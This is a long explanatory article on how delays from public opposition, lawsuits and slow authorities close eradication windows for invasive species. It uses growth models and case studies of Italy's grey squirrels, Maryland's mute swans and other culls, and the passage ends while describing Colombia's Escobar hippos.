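# How public opposition, lawsuits and slow authorities make eradications come too late

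## What an eradication window is and how delay closes it

An eradication window is the period in which an authority can still remove every individual of an invading population with the means it has or could get. The window opens when the first animals or plants arrive and closes once the population has outgrown those means. Sometimes it closes before anybody notices the invader, and sometimes while people argue over whether to kill it, who should pay and who has the power to decide. The window closed during such a dispute over the grey squirrel in Italy, where a lawsuit halted a removal at its start. The effect of such a delay depends largely on how fast the population grows.

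### Eradication, control and containment

An invasive species is one that people have brought outside its native range, where it spreads and does harm. Not every introduced species is invasive. Graham, Benkwitt and Jones note in *Species eradication for ecosystem restoration* that some even take over the role of a lost native species. The brown tree snake, by contrast, has eliminated nine of Guam's eleven native land bird species since it arrived in the 1940s.

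Eradication means removing every individual of a population from a defined area, with none expected to return. Bomford and O'Brien add that the campaign must have an end date, since killing without one is in practice control (*Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, 2020, a feasibility study whose text goes back to the 1990s). Control means continually removing individuals to keep a population low without eliminating it, while containment keeps a population inside a boundary without removing it. Real programmes do not always fit these definitions. In *The large-scale removal of mammalian invasive alien species in Northern Europe*, Robertson, Adriaens and colleagues (2016) reviewed 15 large programmes and found several that had cleared an area completely but went on trapping along its edge, because the same species still lived in the neighbouring area. If such cases count as successes,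 twelve of the 15 programmes succeeded.

An authority that prefers control to eradication may have a sound economic reason rather than have missed an opportunity. Eradication costs a great deal at first and then nothing, but its benefits arrive over decades, and economists give distant benefits less weight. In a hypothetical calculation by Bomford and O'Brien, an eradication that pays for itself within 30 years at a discount rate of zero does not do so at 10 per cent.

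Bomford and O'Brien give three conditions without which eradication fails: (1) removal must exceed increase at every population density, (2) no animals may come in from outside, and (3) the method must put every animal that can breed at risk. Byrom and Parkes, in *Applying the seven rules for eradication to pest-free New Zealand*, treat the same three as critical. They rank social and economic conditions lower, but these must still allow managers to meet the critical three. Human disputes can therefore make an eradication fail by preventing managers from meeting one of them. A ban on the only poison that reaches all the animals breaks the third condition, and so does a landowner who keeps the trappers out. A cut in the number of trappers may break the first.

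The first condition must still hold when only one breeding pair is left. Bomford and O'Brien quote the New Zealand ecologist John Parkes as saying that "an operation that kills 99% of the population is a failure". If ten of 1,000 animals survive and the population doubles every year, it is back at 1,000 in less than seven years.

### A worked example

If a population of 1,000 animals doubles every year, a crew working after each breeding season that can remove 1,500 animals a year will eradicate it in two years. In the first year the population grows to 2,000 and the crew removes 1,500, leaving 500. In the second year the 500 become 1,000, and the crew removes them all.

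Suppose instead that the population grows undisturbed for a while before the crew starts. At 1,500 animals, breeding adds as many as the crew removes, so the population stays the same size. Above 1,500, breeding adds more than the crew removes, and the crew can never finish, even working at full strength every year. A population that doubles in a year grows from 1,000 to 1,500 in about seven months (log₂ 1.5 ≈ 0.585 years), so the eradication window for this crew is about seven months.

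| Delay before work starts | Animals at the start | Years of work | Animals killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 2 | 2,500 |
| 3 months | 1,189 | 3 | about 3,500 |
| 6 months | 1,414 | 5 | about 6,250 |
| 12 months | 2,000 | no end | 1,500 every year |

A six-month delay here more than doubles the number of animals the crew has to kill, though it does not prevent eradication. That increase should matter to anyone who objects to the killing, and Robertson and colleagues recommend a rapid response to new arrivals partly on animal welfare grounds.

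The example's main simplification is that the crew removes 1,500 animals a year however few are left, which real crews cannot do. On New Zealand's Raoul Island, which covers 2,943 hectares, hunters needed 1,000 hunter-days to find and remove the last feral goat, and the last five goats cost $10,000 each, according to Bomford and O'Brien. A more pessimistic model assumes that the crew removes a fixed share of the remaining animals each year. If the population doubles yearly, that share must exceed half for the population to shrink. At 60 per cent, the population falls by a fifth each year, and 1,000 animals take about 31 years to fall to one. Managers therefore change methods near the end, bringing in trained dogs or releasing radio-collared goats that join the remaining wild ones and reveal where they are.

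The example also assumes a constant growth rate. During the 12-year campaign on Raoul Island, the vegetation recovered and the better-fed survivors doubled their birth rate. They also learned to avoid hunters and dogs. The example has some error in the other direction too, because very small populations sometimes die out unaided when animals fail to find mates, though nobody can count on this. The example also assumes a fixed crew size. If the authority can hire a second crew of the same size, the critical number rises to 3,000 animals and the window lasts 19 months. Each doubling of the crew lengthens the window by the time the population takes to double, but it also doubles the cost.

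### Measuring delay in doubling times

Seven months would matter much less for a species that breeds slowly. A more useful measure is the delay divided by the doubling time, which is how long a population, or the area it occupies, takes to double. A delay of one doubling time doubles the task, two quadruple it, and three multiply it by eight. In the example, the window was 0.585 doubling times long.

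Bomford and O'Brien report yearly growth rates for culled populations of four feral mammals, from which the doubling times follow.

| Feral animal | Yearly increase | Doubling time | A two-year delay, in doubling times | Growth over those two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 86% | 1.1 years | 1.8 | 3.5-fold |
| Goat | 75% | 1.2 years | 1.6 | 3.1-fold |
| Donkey | 23% | 3.3 years | 0.6 | 1.5-fold |
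| Horse | 20% | 3.8 years | 0.5 | 1.4-fold |

The same two-year lawsuit could thus leave pigs too numerous to eradicate but the horse population much the same. These rates apply to populations with room to grow. Animals that already fill their habitat hardly increase at all, so the measure is of little use for them. A rodent programme on Lord Howe Island, in Australia, has suffered repeated delays. Rodents that already occupy a whole island cannot spread further, so years of argument there prolong the damage to native wildlife without necessarily making eradication harder.

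Area predicts the cost of an eradication better than the number of animals does. Across 11 successful large removals, Robertson and colleagues found that area explained most of the variation in the labour required, and that the number of animals removed did not add significantly to the explanation. Doubling the area lowered the cost per square kilometre by about 10 per cent, so the total cost rose by about 80 per cent. The sample is small, and nearly all the removals used traps that paid staff checked every day, so the figure may not apply to poisoning or shooting.

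Direct estimates of how long windows last are rare. In *Using structured eradication feasibility assessment to prioritize the management*, Booy, Robertson and colleagues (2020) had 34 specialists judge 95 species that threaten the European Union. Of the 17 species not yet established that ranked highest for eradication on arrival, ten had a window of a year or less, including two with less than two months. Of the 14 top-ranked species already established in small areas, 12 had one to three years. These are expert judgements reached through group discussion, and nobody has tested them against outcomes, but they suggest a scale for judging delays. The British government's scheme for choosing targets scores the window of opportunity alongside cost and public acceptability, according to the GB Non-Native Species Secretariat's *Risk management* page.

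### From detection to field work

Several decisions come between the first confirmed sighting and the first trap. A public body has to accept that it has jurisdiction, the legal power to decide and act there. It has to choose eradication over control, and somebody has to pay. Bomford and O'Brien observe that politicians usually want reliable information on the harm a species does before they commit themselves. This is a problem early on, because a small new population has not yet done much harm. A regulator has to permit the method and weigh the danger to non-target species, the animals or plants that a poison or trap harms unintentionally. That danger can be large. In the British campaign against the muskrat, trappers caught seven other animals for every muskrat. Landowners have to allow access, or a statute has to override them. Opponents may ask a court to intervene at any point.

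Some legislators have tried to set time limits on this sequence. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1143/2014* (2014) requires a member state that detects a listed species to notify the European Commission without delay and to apply eradication measures within three months of the notification. Within two months of detection, the state may decide not to eradicate if it can show that eradication is technically unfeasible, that the cost would be disproportionate, or that the available methods would do very serious harm. The Commission then has two months to put a draft rejection before a committee. Four months can therefore pass before the committee sees the draft, although the state must meanwhile keep the species from spreading to its neighbours. States have no duty to rapidly eradicate species that are not on the list. A state may ban their import and sale at once, but it has up to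 24 months to complete the risk assessment that could lead to listing. Even the three-month limit is not especially fast compared with the windows that Booy and colleagues estimated.

Public opposition, legal challenges and slow authorities can each hold up the sequence. Public opposition has no legal force of its own, so it works through people who have power, such as ministers, funders and landowners. *Conflict in invasive species management* (Crowley, Hinchliffe and McDonald, 2017) describes how criticism of the shooting of more than 600 horses in an Australian national park led to a ban on aerial culling, which ruled out that method for later operations too. A legal challenge must come from somebody with standing, the legal right to bring that particular case. It may produce an injunction, a binding court order that forbids or suspends the work, often before the judge has decided who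 is right. An authority can therefore win the case after the window has closed. Authorities can also cause delays when nobody opposes the work, because budgets arrive late, agencies disagree about whose job it is, or a permit sits unprocessed. This kind of delay is the hardest of the three to document because an agency's inaction, unlike a court order, usually has no date.

The causes of delay reinforce one another. Crowley and colleagues cite a study of Canadian efforts to stop the emerald ash borer, a beetle that kills ash trees, by felling a belt of trees in its path. Landowners who felt that officials had consulted them only as a formality became less willing to cooperate. Opposition can also grow with time. Bomford and O'Brien think support for removal is likely to be strongest before people get used to living with a pest. In Chicago, where monk parakeets arrived less than 50 years ago,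 residents have come to see the birds as a symbol of the city and have fought attempts to control them. As a pest population grows, eradication also requires more killing and more money, which gives people new reasons to object.

Delays add up when they follow one another, but when they run at the same time, only the longest counts. Suppose that in the worked example a dispute over money takes three months, then a permit takes three more and a lawsuit another three. After nine months there are 1,682 animals and the crew can no longer finish, so the window has closed. If any one of the three delays had been avoided, there would have been 1,414 animals, which the crew could still have removed, though slowly.

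### When a delay counts as the cause of failure

When an eradication fails, the agency has a motive to blame the people who stopped the work, and those people have a motive to say it would have failed anyway. To show that a delay caused the failure, one has to establish that eradication was achievable when the work stopped, that the dispute stopped it, and that eradication was no longer achievable when the work could resume.

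The first part is often the hardest to show, because it concerns something that never happened. The three biological conditions and comparisons with completed campaigns can help. Robertson and colleagues record that removing the coypu, a large South American rodent, from eastern England took 192 trapper-years over about 19,000 square kilometres. The failed British campaign against American mink in the 1960s had 77 trapper-years for an area nearly ten times as large, and mink were still escaping from fur farms. If someone had challenged that campaign in court, it would have been easy to blame the lawsuit for the failure, but probably wrong.

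The second part requires that a crew had money, permits and access, and would have kept working without the dispute. Where several delays followed one another, as in the nine-month example, the finding applies to all of them together, and blaming only the last would be arbitrary.

The third part depends on what resources the authority could have obtained. After a year's delay, the 2,000 animals in the example are too many for one crew but not for two. If a lawsuit caused that delay and the government could have paid for a second crew afterwards but chose not to, the window was still open when the case ended, and the government closed it by refusing to pay.

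## The grey squirrel in Italy, from 1948 to today

The grey squirrels of Piedmont, in north-west Italy, descend from four North American animals that somebody released at Candiolo, near Turin, in 1948. Bertolino, Cordero di Montezemolo and colleagues (2014), in *A grey future for Europe*, reconstructed their spread from old records, questionnaires and field surveys. In 1970 the squirrels still lived only in the woods of Stupinigi, on the outskirts of Turin. The Italian government's management plan for the species, *Piano di gestione nazionale dello Scoiattolo grigio (Sciurus carolinensis)* (Bertolino, La Morgia and Genovesi, 2023), puts their range at that time at about 12 km². By 1990 they occupied 220 km².

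Grey squirrels spread more slowly here than in England or Ireland. The woods on the Po plain are small and about a kilometre apart, but a grey squirrel can detect a wood from only 300 or 400 metres away. Bertolino and colleagues also suspect that squirrels left a good wood only once it was full. The isolation of the woods should have made eradication easier, since trappers can clear separate woods one at a time if few animals cross between them.

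Grey squirrels harm native red squirrels by competing with them for food, not by attacking them. They digest acorns better and dig up the seeds that red squirrels bury for the winter. Young red squirrels then gain less weight, and fewer survive their first year. In Britain grey squirrels also carry a poxvirus that kills red squirrels, but researchers who looked for it in Piedmont and Lombardy found no sign of it.

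Between 1970 and 2010, red squirrels disappeared from 120 of the 194 map squares (each 2 km by 2 km) they had occupied within the grey squirrel's eventual range. Woodland loss is an unlikely cause, because Bertolino and colleagues found that woodland cover had barely changed. Red squirrels vanished even from forests of more than 100 hectares, where they should have survived, while they were spreading in other fragmented parts of northern Italy that had no grey squirrels. This is strong evidence that grey squirrels replace red ones. The public can easily miss the change, because a park that loses its red squirrels still has grey ones, and damage to Italian trees and crops has so far been slight.

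### The trial at Racconigi

In 1996 the National Wildlife Institute, the government's wildlife agency, and the University of Turin proposed a trial removal in a single park. According to *The grey squirrel in Italy* (Genovesi 2000), its purposes were to find out whether eradication was feasible, develop a humane method, test the squirrels for the virus and produce an eradication plan. Genovesi coordinated the project and became one of the two defendants in the case that followed, so his account is detailed but not independent.

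The Institute discussed the project beforehand with the main conservation organisations, animal rights groups and local political parties. In response to their comments, it decided to test whether trappers could anaesthetise each squirrel with halothane gas before killing it. WWF and other national organisations supported the programme. The Institute presented it to all the parties involved in April 1997 and began work in May.

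Racconigi is a fenced park of 150 hectares, about half of it wooded, and was closed to the public. Researchers had estimated that it held about 350 squirrels, or 300 to 350 in later accounts, by marking some and counting how many turned up in later catches. The team set 150 live traps baited with maize and checked them every morning. They put each captured squirrel in a sealed box with halothane, while a vet watched for signs of stress and timed how long it took to lose consciousness, which was less than a minute. The team then killed the animal, took a blood sample and did an autopsy.

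In about ten days the team caught 188 squirrels, more than half of the estimated population. The national plan lists eight days of trapping by two people. Trapping was clearly fast while squirrels were plentiful. Genovesi plotted the catch of each session against the running total, which can indicate when a population will run out, but found only a loose relation (R² = 0.16). He acknowledged that because the trial ended early, it was impossible to estimate the effort needed to remove all the squirrels.

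### Three criminal charges

In June 1997 three animal rights groups took Genovesi and the director of the Institute to court. Genovesi calls the groups radical but does not name them. They alleged illegal hunting, damage to state property and cruelty to animals, and the trapping stopped.

Accounts differ on who sued. In *Sciurus Carolinensis goes to Europe*, a 2021 student law review article, Petrachi names the environmental association Legambiente as the plaintiff and describes poisoned traps. The poison is almost certainly a mistake, because the procedure at Racconigi depended on catching the squirrels alive. Petrachi took these details from a later article, so the plaintiff's name is doubtful too. Neither Petrachi nor Genovesi quotes the people who sued, so one has to infer their reasoning largely from the charges.

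It is also unclear whether a judge ordered the trapping to stop. Bertolino (2008), in *Introduction of the American grey squirrel (Sciurus carolinensis) in Europe*, writes that a court stopped the trial eradication. Genovesi's 2000 paper mentions no such order, and the abstract of Bertolino (2003), *Spread and attempted eradication of the grey squirrel (Sciurus carolinensis) in Italy*, attributes the suspension to the legal action itself. There may never have been an injunction, since two officials were facing criminal charges for killing squirrels and had reason enough to stop without one.

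The charge of illegal hunting depended on whether the trial was research or pest control. The Institute authorised all wildlife research in Italy and needed nobody's permission for its own, but it had no power to carry out pest control. Petrachi explains that Piedmont had delegated wildlife control to its provinces, and that the national wildlife law of 1992 had no rules on eradicating introduced species. If the trial was pest control, the Institute had killed 188 wild animals without the authority to do so. Both views were arguable, because the team was testing a method and collecting samples, but it had also called the trial an "experimental eradication" and set out to remove a whole population.

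The charge of damage to state property rested on the principle that wild animals in Italy belong to the state, which the plaintiffs interpreted as protecting introduced species too. An official of the Ministry of the Environment testified that the trial eradication was meant to protect the red squirrel, which was also state property. The cruelty charge concerned two lactating females that the team had killed, whose young would presumably have starved.

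Giorgio Celli, an entomologist and popular presenter of wildlife programmes who won a seat in the European Parliament for the Greens, backed the plaintiffs during the trial. The Institute had adopted the use of anaesthetic after consulting animal rights groups, but some newspapers and broadcasters compared it to a gas chamber. The groups also asked the prime minister to suspend the two officials and close the Institute.

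In December 1999 the judge convicted both men of illegal hunting and cruelty but acquitted them of damaging state property. The sentence was a fine of about $1,500 and 20 days in jail, which the judge commuted to a further $750. Both men appealed. Genovesi, writing in 2000, expected the appeal to take years, but Bertolino reports that they were acquitted that July. (Petrachi dates the two judgments to November 1999 and June 2000, and Genovesi later gave 2001 as the end of the case.) By then, all work on the eradication had been halted for three years.

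### How far the squirrels spread in three years

*Grey squirrel Sciurus carolinensis management in Italy* (Wauters, Gurnell and colleagues, 1997) gave the squirrel's range in Piedmont as 350 km². The paper appeared in June 1997, the month the trapping stopped. *Biotic invasions in Europe* (Genovesi, 2002) put the range at 880 km² in the winter of 1999–2000. By 2010 it had reached 2,016 km², according to Bertolino and colleagues, and the national plan gives more than 2,000 km² for 2015.

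| Date | Range in Piedmont | Doublings since the previous date | Doubling time in that interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 12 km² | – | – |
| 1990 | 220 km² | 4.2 | 5 years |
| 1996–97 | 350 km² | 0.7 | about 10 years |
| Winter 1999–2000 | 880 km² | 1.3 | about 2½ years |
| 2010 | 2,016 km² | 1.2 | about 8 years |

The recorded range grew by 1.3 doublings during the suspension, but a change of method probably explains much of the increase. Real growth of that size is hard to believe, because the squirrels would have had to slow down before the lawsuit, spread four times as fast during it and then slow down again. The figure for 1999–2000 comes from a survey with hair tubes, baited tubes that collect a few hairs from each animal that enters, while the 1997 figure comes from different data. The later survey may well have detected squirrels that were already there in 1997.

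Without the 1997 figure, growth looks steadier. The range grew from 220 to 881 km² in ten years, doubling every five years. At that rate, it would have been nearer 580 km² than 350 in 1997, and would have grown to about 1.5 times its size during a three-year suspension. The suspension therefore made the invaded area between 1.5 and 2.5 times as large. If the relation between area and cost that Robertson and colleagues found also holds for squirrels, eradication became 1.4 to 2.2 times as expensive. That is a large increase, but it would make an affordable eradication impossible only if the budget had been tight from the start.

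The location of the new range may have mattered more than its size, because in continuous forest neighbouring squirrels can quickly refill an area that trappers have cleared. In 1997, according to Genovesi, the squirrels lived in scattered woods on the plain, mostly on estates and around villas, at least seven kilometres from the continuous forests of the Alps and the Barolo hills. Two or three years later they had reached the edge of the Alps and the hills around Turin. Bertolino and colleagues calculate that woods in the area the squirrels colonised after 1990 averaged 13 hectares, compared with 3 hectares in the older range.

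Grey squirrels kept spreading in Italy, but more slowly than an early forecast had suggested, which gave the authorities more time. Genovesi cited a model in which the squirrels would colonise the Alps by 2007, yet in 2014 Bertolino and colleagues described them as still approaching the Alpine valleys. In 2008 Bertolino reported a later simulation; in the worse of its two scenarios, the squirrels would reach France and Switzerland within 20 to 30 years. When the national plan appeared in 2023, Italy was still the only country in continental Europe with established populations.

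### Whether the lawsuit ended the chance of eradication

Bertolino and Genovesi blame the three-year suspension for the failure to eradicate the grey squirrel. They are right only if eradication was achievable in June 1997, the lawsuit prevented it, and it was no longer achievable by July 2000.

Eradicating the grey squirrel from Piedmont in 1997 was plausible but unproven. The Racconigi trial was little guide to whether trappers could have cleared the whole range, because it covered only 1.5 km² out of at least 350, inside a fence. Better evidence came almost twenty years later from Perugia, in central Italy, where grey squirrels occupied about 40 km² in 2015. A removal programme that started in 2016 had reduced this to about 3 km² by the end of 2018, although squirrels remained in two separate areas. The Piedmont range of 1997 was at least nine times as large as Perugia's. Its size alone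 did not rule out success, since trappers in eastern England had removed the coypu from a far larger area. But nobody had yet drawn up a plan for Piedmont, and many of the squirrels lived on private land. *Restricted access to private properties limits management of invasive alien species* (Bertolino, 2021) describes three local grey squirrel eradications in Italy that failed because trappers could not enter private property.

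The lawsuit clearly stopped the trial, but it is much less clear that it stopped an eradication, because the trial was meant to establish whether one was worth attempting. A full campaign would still have needed a budget, permits from the provinces and the consent of landowners. The gap in the law also existed before the plaintiffs used it. Even without a lawsuit, the Institute could hardly have led a removal across hundreds of square kilometres, since that would not have counted as research.

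Eradication may still have been possible at the time of the acquittal in 2000. Genovesi wrote in 2002 that it could still be done with a strong commitment from the highest levels of the state, including special legal powers and substantial money. Bertolino later gave "logistical, political and social reasons" for the judgement that eradication was impracticable, and only the logistical ones concern the number and spread of the squirrels. But while the convictions still stood, the Institute had already advised the Ministry to give up on complete removal and concentrate on protecting red squirrels and slowing the spread of grey ones.

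No coordinated removal began in Piedmont for about another decade. In that time the range doubled 1.2 times, roughly matching the highest estimate for the suspension and twice the lower one. The lawsuit may have contributed to this delay too, because officials who had seen two colleagues convicted over ten days of trapping had a reason to avoid the subject. But that is a guess about their motives, and a lack of money or interest would explain the delay equally well.

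New introductions would have threatened even a successful eradication. Bertolino and colleagues count at least 20 separate introductions of grey squirrels in Italy, and the pet trade in them remained legal until 2013. The lawsuit ended a promising test and caused a three-year delay in which the task grew by at least half, but the evidence doesn't show that Italy would have eradicated the squirrels without it.

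### The Bern Convention file and the return of the trappers

In December 1999, the committee that oversees the Bern Convention, a European wildlife treaty, asked Italy to eradicate the grey squirrel. Genovesi dates the convictions of two Italian officials for starting that work to the same month. The committee's further recommendations, in 2005 and 2007, concentrated on a separate population in the Ticino valley, near the Swiss border. The Council of Europe's *Eradication and trade of the American Grey squirrel (Sciurus carolinensis)* page dates the opening of a case file for a possible breach of the convention to 2008.

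The file stayed open for eight years, and the Italian government had to report on its progress every year. The process led to an agreement on squirrel control, which the Ministry of the Environment signed with Piedmont, Lombardy and Liguria in 2009, and to a decree by three ministers in December 2012 against trading, breeding and keeping grey squirrels. According to the Italian Ministry of the Environment's report *Eradication and trade of the American grey squirrel (Sciurus carolinensis)* (2015), shops had stopped selling the squirrels, although the five enforcement offices that replied had not imposed any penalties. The committee closed the file in 2016, after two requests from Italy. By then, the squirrel's range in Piedmont had more than doubled since the first recommendation.

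Organised trapping resumed with EC-SQUARE, a project in the same three regions, co-financed by the European Union, that ended in March 2015. According to Regions4's *EC-SQUARE* (2019) summary, only control was possible in Piedmont, because the squirrels occupied more than 2,000 km². The teams there worked along the southern and western edges of the range, where red squirrels still survived, and removed 334 grey squirrels from 16 areas. Two people had earlier caught more than half that number at Racconigi in about ten days. But according to the Ministry, the work saved red squirrel populations in three large lowland forests.

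Opponents went to court again, with three appeals to the regional administrative court and two to the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court. The Ministry reports that none of the appeals overturned the authorisations, and it mentions no suspension of the work. The main difference from 1997 was probably that the regions, the provinces, the parks and the Institute's successor, ISPRA, had all taken part in authorising the removals. The judges had to decide whether these bodies had followed the correct procedure, and no trapper or scientist faced a criminal charge.

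After the court victory, money and access to land were still obstacles. Piedmont approved a control programme for 2016 to 2020 and allocated €20,000 to it, about €10 per square kilometre of invaded range. *Eradication and trade of the American grey squirrel (Sciurus carolinensis)*, a 2016 report by the Italian Ministry of the Environment, warns that Italian law gave the authorities no way to enter private land against the owner's wishes, and that this could make complete eradication impossible. Meanwhile, a reform of provincial government was reducing the number of provincial police, who were responsible for controlling wildlife.

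### Sterilisation at Genoa Nervi

In one part of the project, the managers chose not to kill the squirrels. Grey squirrels had lived since 1966 in the parks of Nervi, a seaside district of Genoa, where visitors fed them and had grown fond of them. The managers expected that killing them would provoke demonstrations, threats to staff and damage to equipment, and that this opposition could stop the project. They decided to trap the squirrels, have vets sterilise them and release them in other city parks.

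The authors of the national plan compare the effort needed to remove the first 188 squirrels at each site.

| | Racconigi, 1997 | Genoa Nervi, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment of captured squirrels | Killed on site | Sterilised and released elsewhere |
| Estimated population | 300–350 | about 200 (132–294) |
| Trap-days (traps × days in use) | 1,044 | 1,296 |
| Days of trapping | 8 | 60 |
| People trapping | 2 | 4 |
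| Person-days | 16 | 240 |

The squirrels at Nervi were not much harder to catch, since the numbers of trap-days were similar. The delay arose because the clinic could operate on only a few animals at a time, so the trappers had to limit their catch when squirrels were most plentiful. The 60 days of trapping were spread from late January to early October, and the remaining females kept breeding. By September 2018 the team had removed 381 squirrels from a population it had estimated at about 200. Surgery and care cost about €110 per animal, on top of the extra labour.

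Removing the squirrels at Nervi without killing them took fifteen times the labour, but killing them might have led to a lawsuit and no removal at all. Opponents stole or damaged some traps, but the work continued, and the catch fell from 2.4 squirrels per session during the project to 0.4 afterwards. By 2018 the team believed it had almost cleared the area.

Nervi could use this slow method because the squirrels there had already filled their habitat. Researchers estimated 181 of them in 2002 and 197 in 2011, a difference well within the margin of error, so a year's delay did not make the task much bigger. The main risk was that some would escape into the forests of the Apennines behind the city. The national plan allows sterilisation only for small, isolated populations and rules it out for large continuous ones such as Piedmont's.

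### New laws and the 2023 plan

Italy has since settled most of the legal question at issue in the 1997 case. A law of December 2015 made eradication, or at least control, the aim of managing introduced species. In 2016 the European Union put the grey squirrel on its list of invasive species, which obliges member states to manage it. A 2017 decree made the regions and the managers of national protected areas responsible for this management. An amendment of December 2022 allows regions to control wildlife in towns, in protected areas and outside the hunting season. Removals under the national plan also need no separate environmental assessment, so opponents have one fewer decision to challenge.

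The plan took longer. Petrachi mentions a May 2020 draft that nobody had put into effect by early 2021. The final version dates from February 2023, more than six years after the European listing. Piero Genovesi, who coordinated the Racconigi trial, is one of its three authors.

In the plan, Bertolino and colleagues set different goals for different regions. They aim for eradication in Liguria, Umbria, Emilia-Romagna and Friuli-Venezia Giulia, where populations are small or recent. After sightings in Friuli-Venezia Giulia in 2021, a team removed six squirrels and then monitored the area for others. Regions the species has not yet reached are to watch for it and remove the first arrivals quickly.

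The table of regional goals lists only control and containment for Piedmont, Lombardy and Veneto. The priorities in Piedmont are to remove isolated groups and to slow the advance towards the Langhe and Roero hills, where hazelnut growers have a lot to lose. According to the plan, trapping in the hills around Turin is possible only with a strong public information campaign. The other public bodies that help the regions with this work must pay for it from their existing budgets.

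## Campaigns and lawsuits against killing animals

Trapping at Racconigi stopped for three years, even though an appeal court acquitted both defendants. Opponents of a cull can delay it for a long time even if they lose in court. A dispute over mute swans in the United States shows more clearly how this happens, because the judge explained in writing why he thought waiting would do little harm.

### How a lawsuit delays a cull

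Mute swans are European birds that people brought to North America as ornaments. In 2003 about 3,600 lived in Maryland, where they fed on the underwater plants of Chesapeake Bay. The state had long controlled them under its own law, as Hindman (2003) told Congress. But in 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the Migratory Bird Treaty Act protected the species. After the ruling, Maryland needed a federal permit to kill swans, and opponents could challenge each permit in court.

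In April 2003 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service allowed Maryland to kill up to 1,500 swans. Animal protection groups sued, partly because the Service had not studied the environmental effects. On 15 May, before any judge had ruled, Maryland agreed to the Service's request to stop shooting, according to The Washington Times (2003). The Service then wrote an environmental assessment and in August issued a permit for 525 swans. The Fund for Animals, a national charity, sued again together with two people who lived near the bay. On 9 September a federal judge, Emmet Sullivan, issued a preliminary injunction that barred Maryland from killing any swans under the permit until he had decided the case.

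To have standing in an American federal court, plaintiffs must show that they themselves would suffer an injury. The two residents relied on their attachment to particular birds. They watched, fed and photographed the swans near their homes, and one had named several swans.

A judge deciding on a preliminary injunction considers whether the plaintiffs are likely to win, whether they would suffer irreparable harm without it, whether it would substantially harm others, and whether it is in the public interest. Strength on one point can make up for weakness on another. In *Fund for Animals v. Norton*, Sullivan (2003) found the irreparable harm so clear that the plaintiffs needed only a "substantial case" rather than a likely win. Maryland objected that the 525 swans were less than 15 per cent of the state's swans and that it would shoot them in remote places. Sullivan was not persuaded, since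 other judges had stopped the killing of bison partly because the mere thought of it distressed the plaintiffs.

Maryland also warned that the 525 surviving swans could form 250 more breeding pairs and produce at least 1,000 young the next year. Sullivan answered that the population was growing by only 9.2 per cent a year, that the state could wait for the next moulting season, when it found swans easiest to kill, and that it could ask for a bigger permit later. The killing could not be undone if the state then lost the case.

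This reasoning assumes that killing cannot be undone but that the effects of delay can. That is reasonable for a population growing by 9.2 per cent a year, which takes almost eight years to double. It would be a serious mistake for feral pigs, which can double in about a year and might become too numerous for the available trappers before the judge decided the case. Sullivan allowed for such cases. He distinguished the swans from an earlier dispute over pine beetles, in which a forest would lose trees whether or not the authorities felled the infested ones, and he accepted that population growth would matter more if the swan case dragged on.

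The case ended without a final judgment. Sullivan had criticised the Service for giving the public only nine working days to comment on its assessment, and for finishing the document in about two weeks although 2,620 individuals and 53 organisations had commented. The Service chose not to defend the assessment. UPI's *Agreement avoids nationwide swan slaughter* (2003) reported that the Service agreed to withdraw every mute swan permit in the country and the Fund agreed to drop its suit. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service promised in its *Withdrawal of Finding of No Significant Impact and Final Environmental Assessment* (2003) to issue no new permits until it had completed another review, so hurrying the first assessment had lost far more time than it saved.

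Maryland's next chance to cull swans came in June 2005, after Congress had limited the act to native birds. The state planned to kill up to 1,000 swans, according to Sullivan's *Memorandum Opinion*, and the Fund sued again. This time Sullivan refused an injunction, and an appeal court upheld his refusal in December 2006 (Environmental Law Reporter, *Fund for Animals, Inc. v. Kempthorne*, 2006). The appeal did not bar the state from culling during those 18 months, because no injunction was in force. An appeal delays a cull only if a court suspends the work or officials decide to wait.

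About 25 months passed between Maryland's agreement to stop shooting and its plan for June 2005. The injunction was in force for only about one of those months. The state's voluntary suspension and the Service's withdrawal of the permits account for nearly all the rest. At 9.2 per cent a year, the swan population would have grown by about a fifth in that time without other controls, such as treating eggs to prevent hatching.

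In Maryland this did not end a chance to eradicate the swans, because the Service intended only to reduce their number in the Atlantic states from about 14,300 to 4,676. In Vermont, however, animal rights groups halted an attempt at eradication, according to Perry and Perry's 2008 review, *Improving interactions between animal rights groups and conservation biologists*. Sullivan's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* describes a suit against the permits of Vermont and five other states.

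The Maryland lawsuits put permits at risk, but no one risked prison. Officials who face criminal charges, as the two Italians did over Racconigi, have a stronger reason to stop an eradication before a judge orders them to.

### Pressure without a court

Opponents can also delay a removal without suing. Deak, Ostendorf and colleagues (2019) report in *The Significance of Social Perceptions in Implementing Successful Feral Cat Management Strategies* that the eradication of stoats on D'Urville Island, New Zealand, started ten years late because too few residents accepted it. Acceptance also depends on the species. Residents of Waiheke and Pitt, two other New Zealand islands, welcomed the removal of mice and feral cats but wanted to keep the feral pigs, which they hunted.

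In about 2000, the Royal Botanic Gardens in Melbourne began to cull grey-headed flying foxes, large fruit bats that were damaging its trees. Campaigners threatened to cut down a tree for every bat killed, and vandals damaged the gardens. *Environmental wrongs and animal rights*, an account of this dispute and the one at Racconigi, describes how the managers gave up the cull. In March 2003 they used noise to drive out the whole colony in two weeks, although the bats flew to other parks instead of the site prepared for them. The bats were a declining native species, so the protest did not prevent the removal of an invader. It probably led to a better method, since several bat experts had predicted that a cull would fail.

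A delay is often harder to end when there is no court case. When a judge explains what is wrong with a permit, the agency can correct it or appeal. When a minister delays an eradication for fear of bad publicity, there is no ruling to appeal. But a minister can change his mind in a few months, as one did in Colombia in 2026.

### The hippos of Colombia

In 1981 Pablo Escobar, head of the Medellín drug cartel, bought three female hippos and one male for the private zoo on his estate, Hacienda Nápoles. Police killed Escobar in December 1993. According to Radio Salta's *Colombia empezó a sacrificar los hipopótamos de Pablo Escobar* (2026), the state then sent most of his animals to zoos but left the hippos behind because they were difficult to move and expensive to keep. There were probably about a dozen by then, if the herd grew at its long-term average rate. They later reached the Magdalena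 river, less than 15 kilometres from the estate.

*Pablo Escobar avait fait venir 4 hippopotames dans son zoo privé*, an article on the popular French website Demotivateur, recounts the first attempt to control the hippos by killing them. In 2009 hunters with official permission shot a hippo called Pepe. A photograph of the dead animal caused an outcry, and in 2012 a judge banned hippo hunting. For most of the time since, the authorities have relied on sterilising the hippos and finding foreign zoos to take them.

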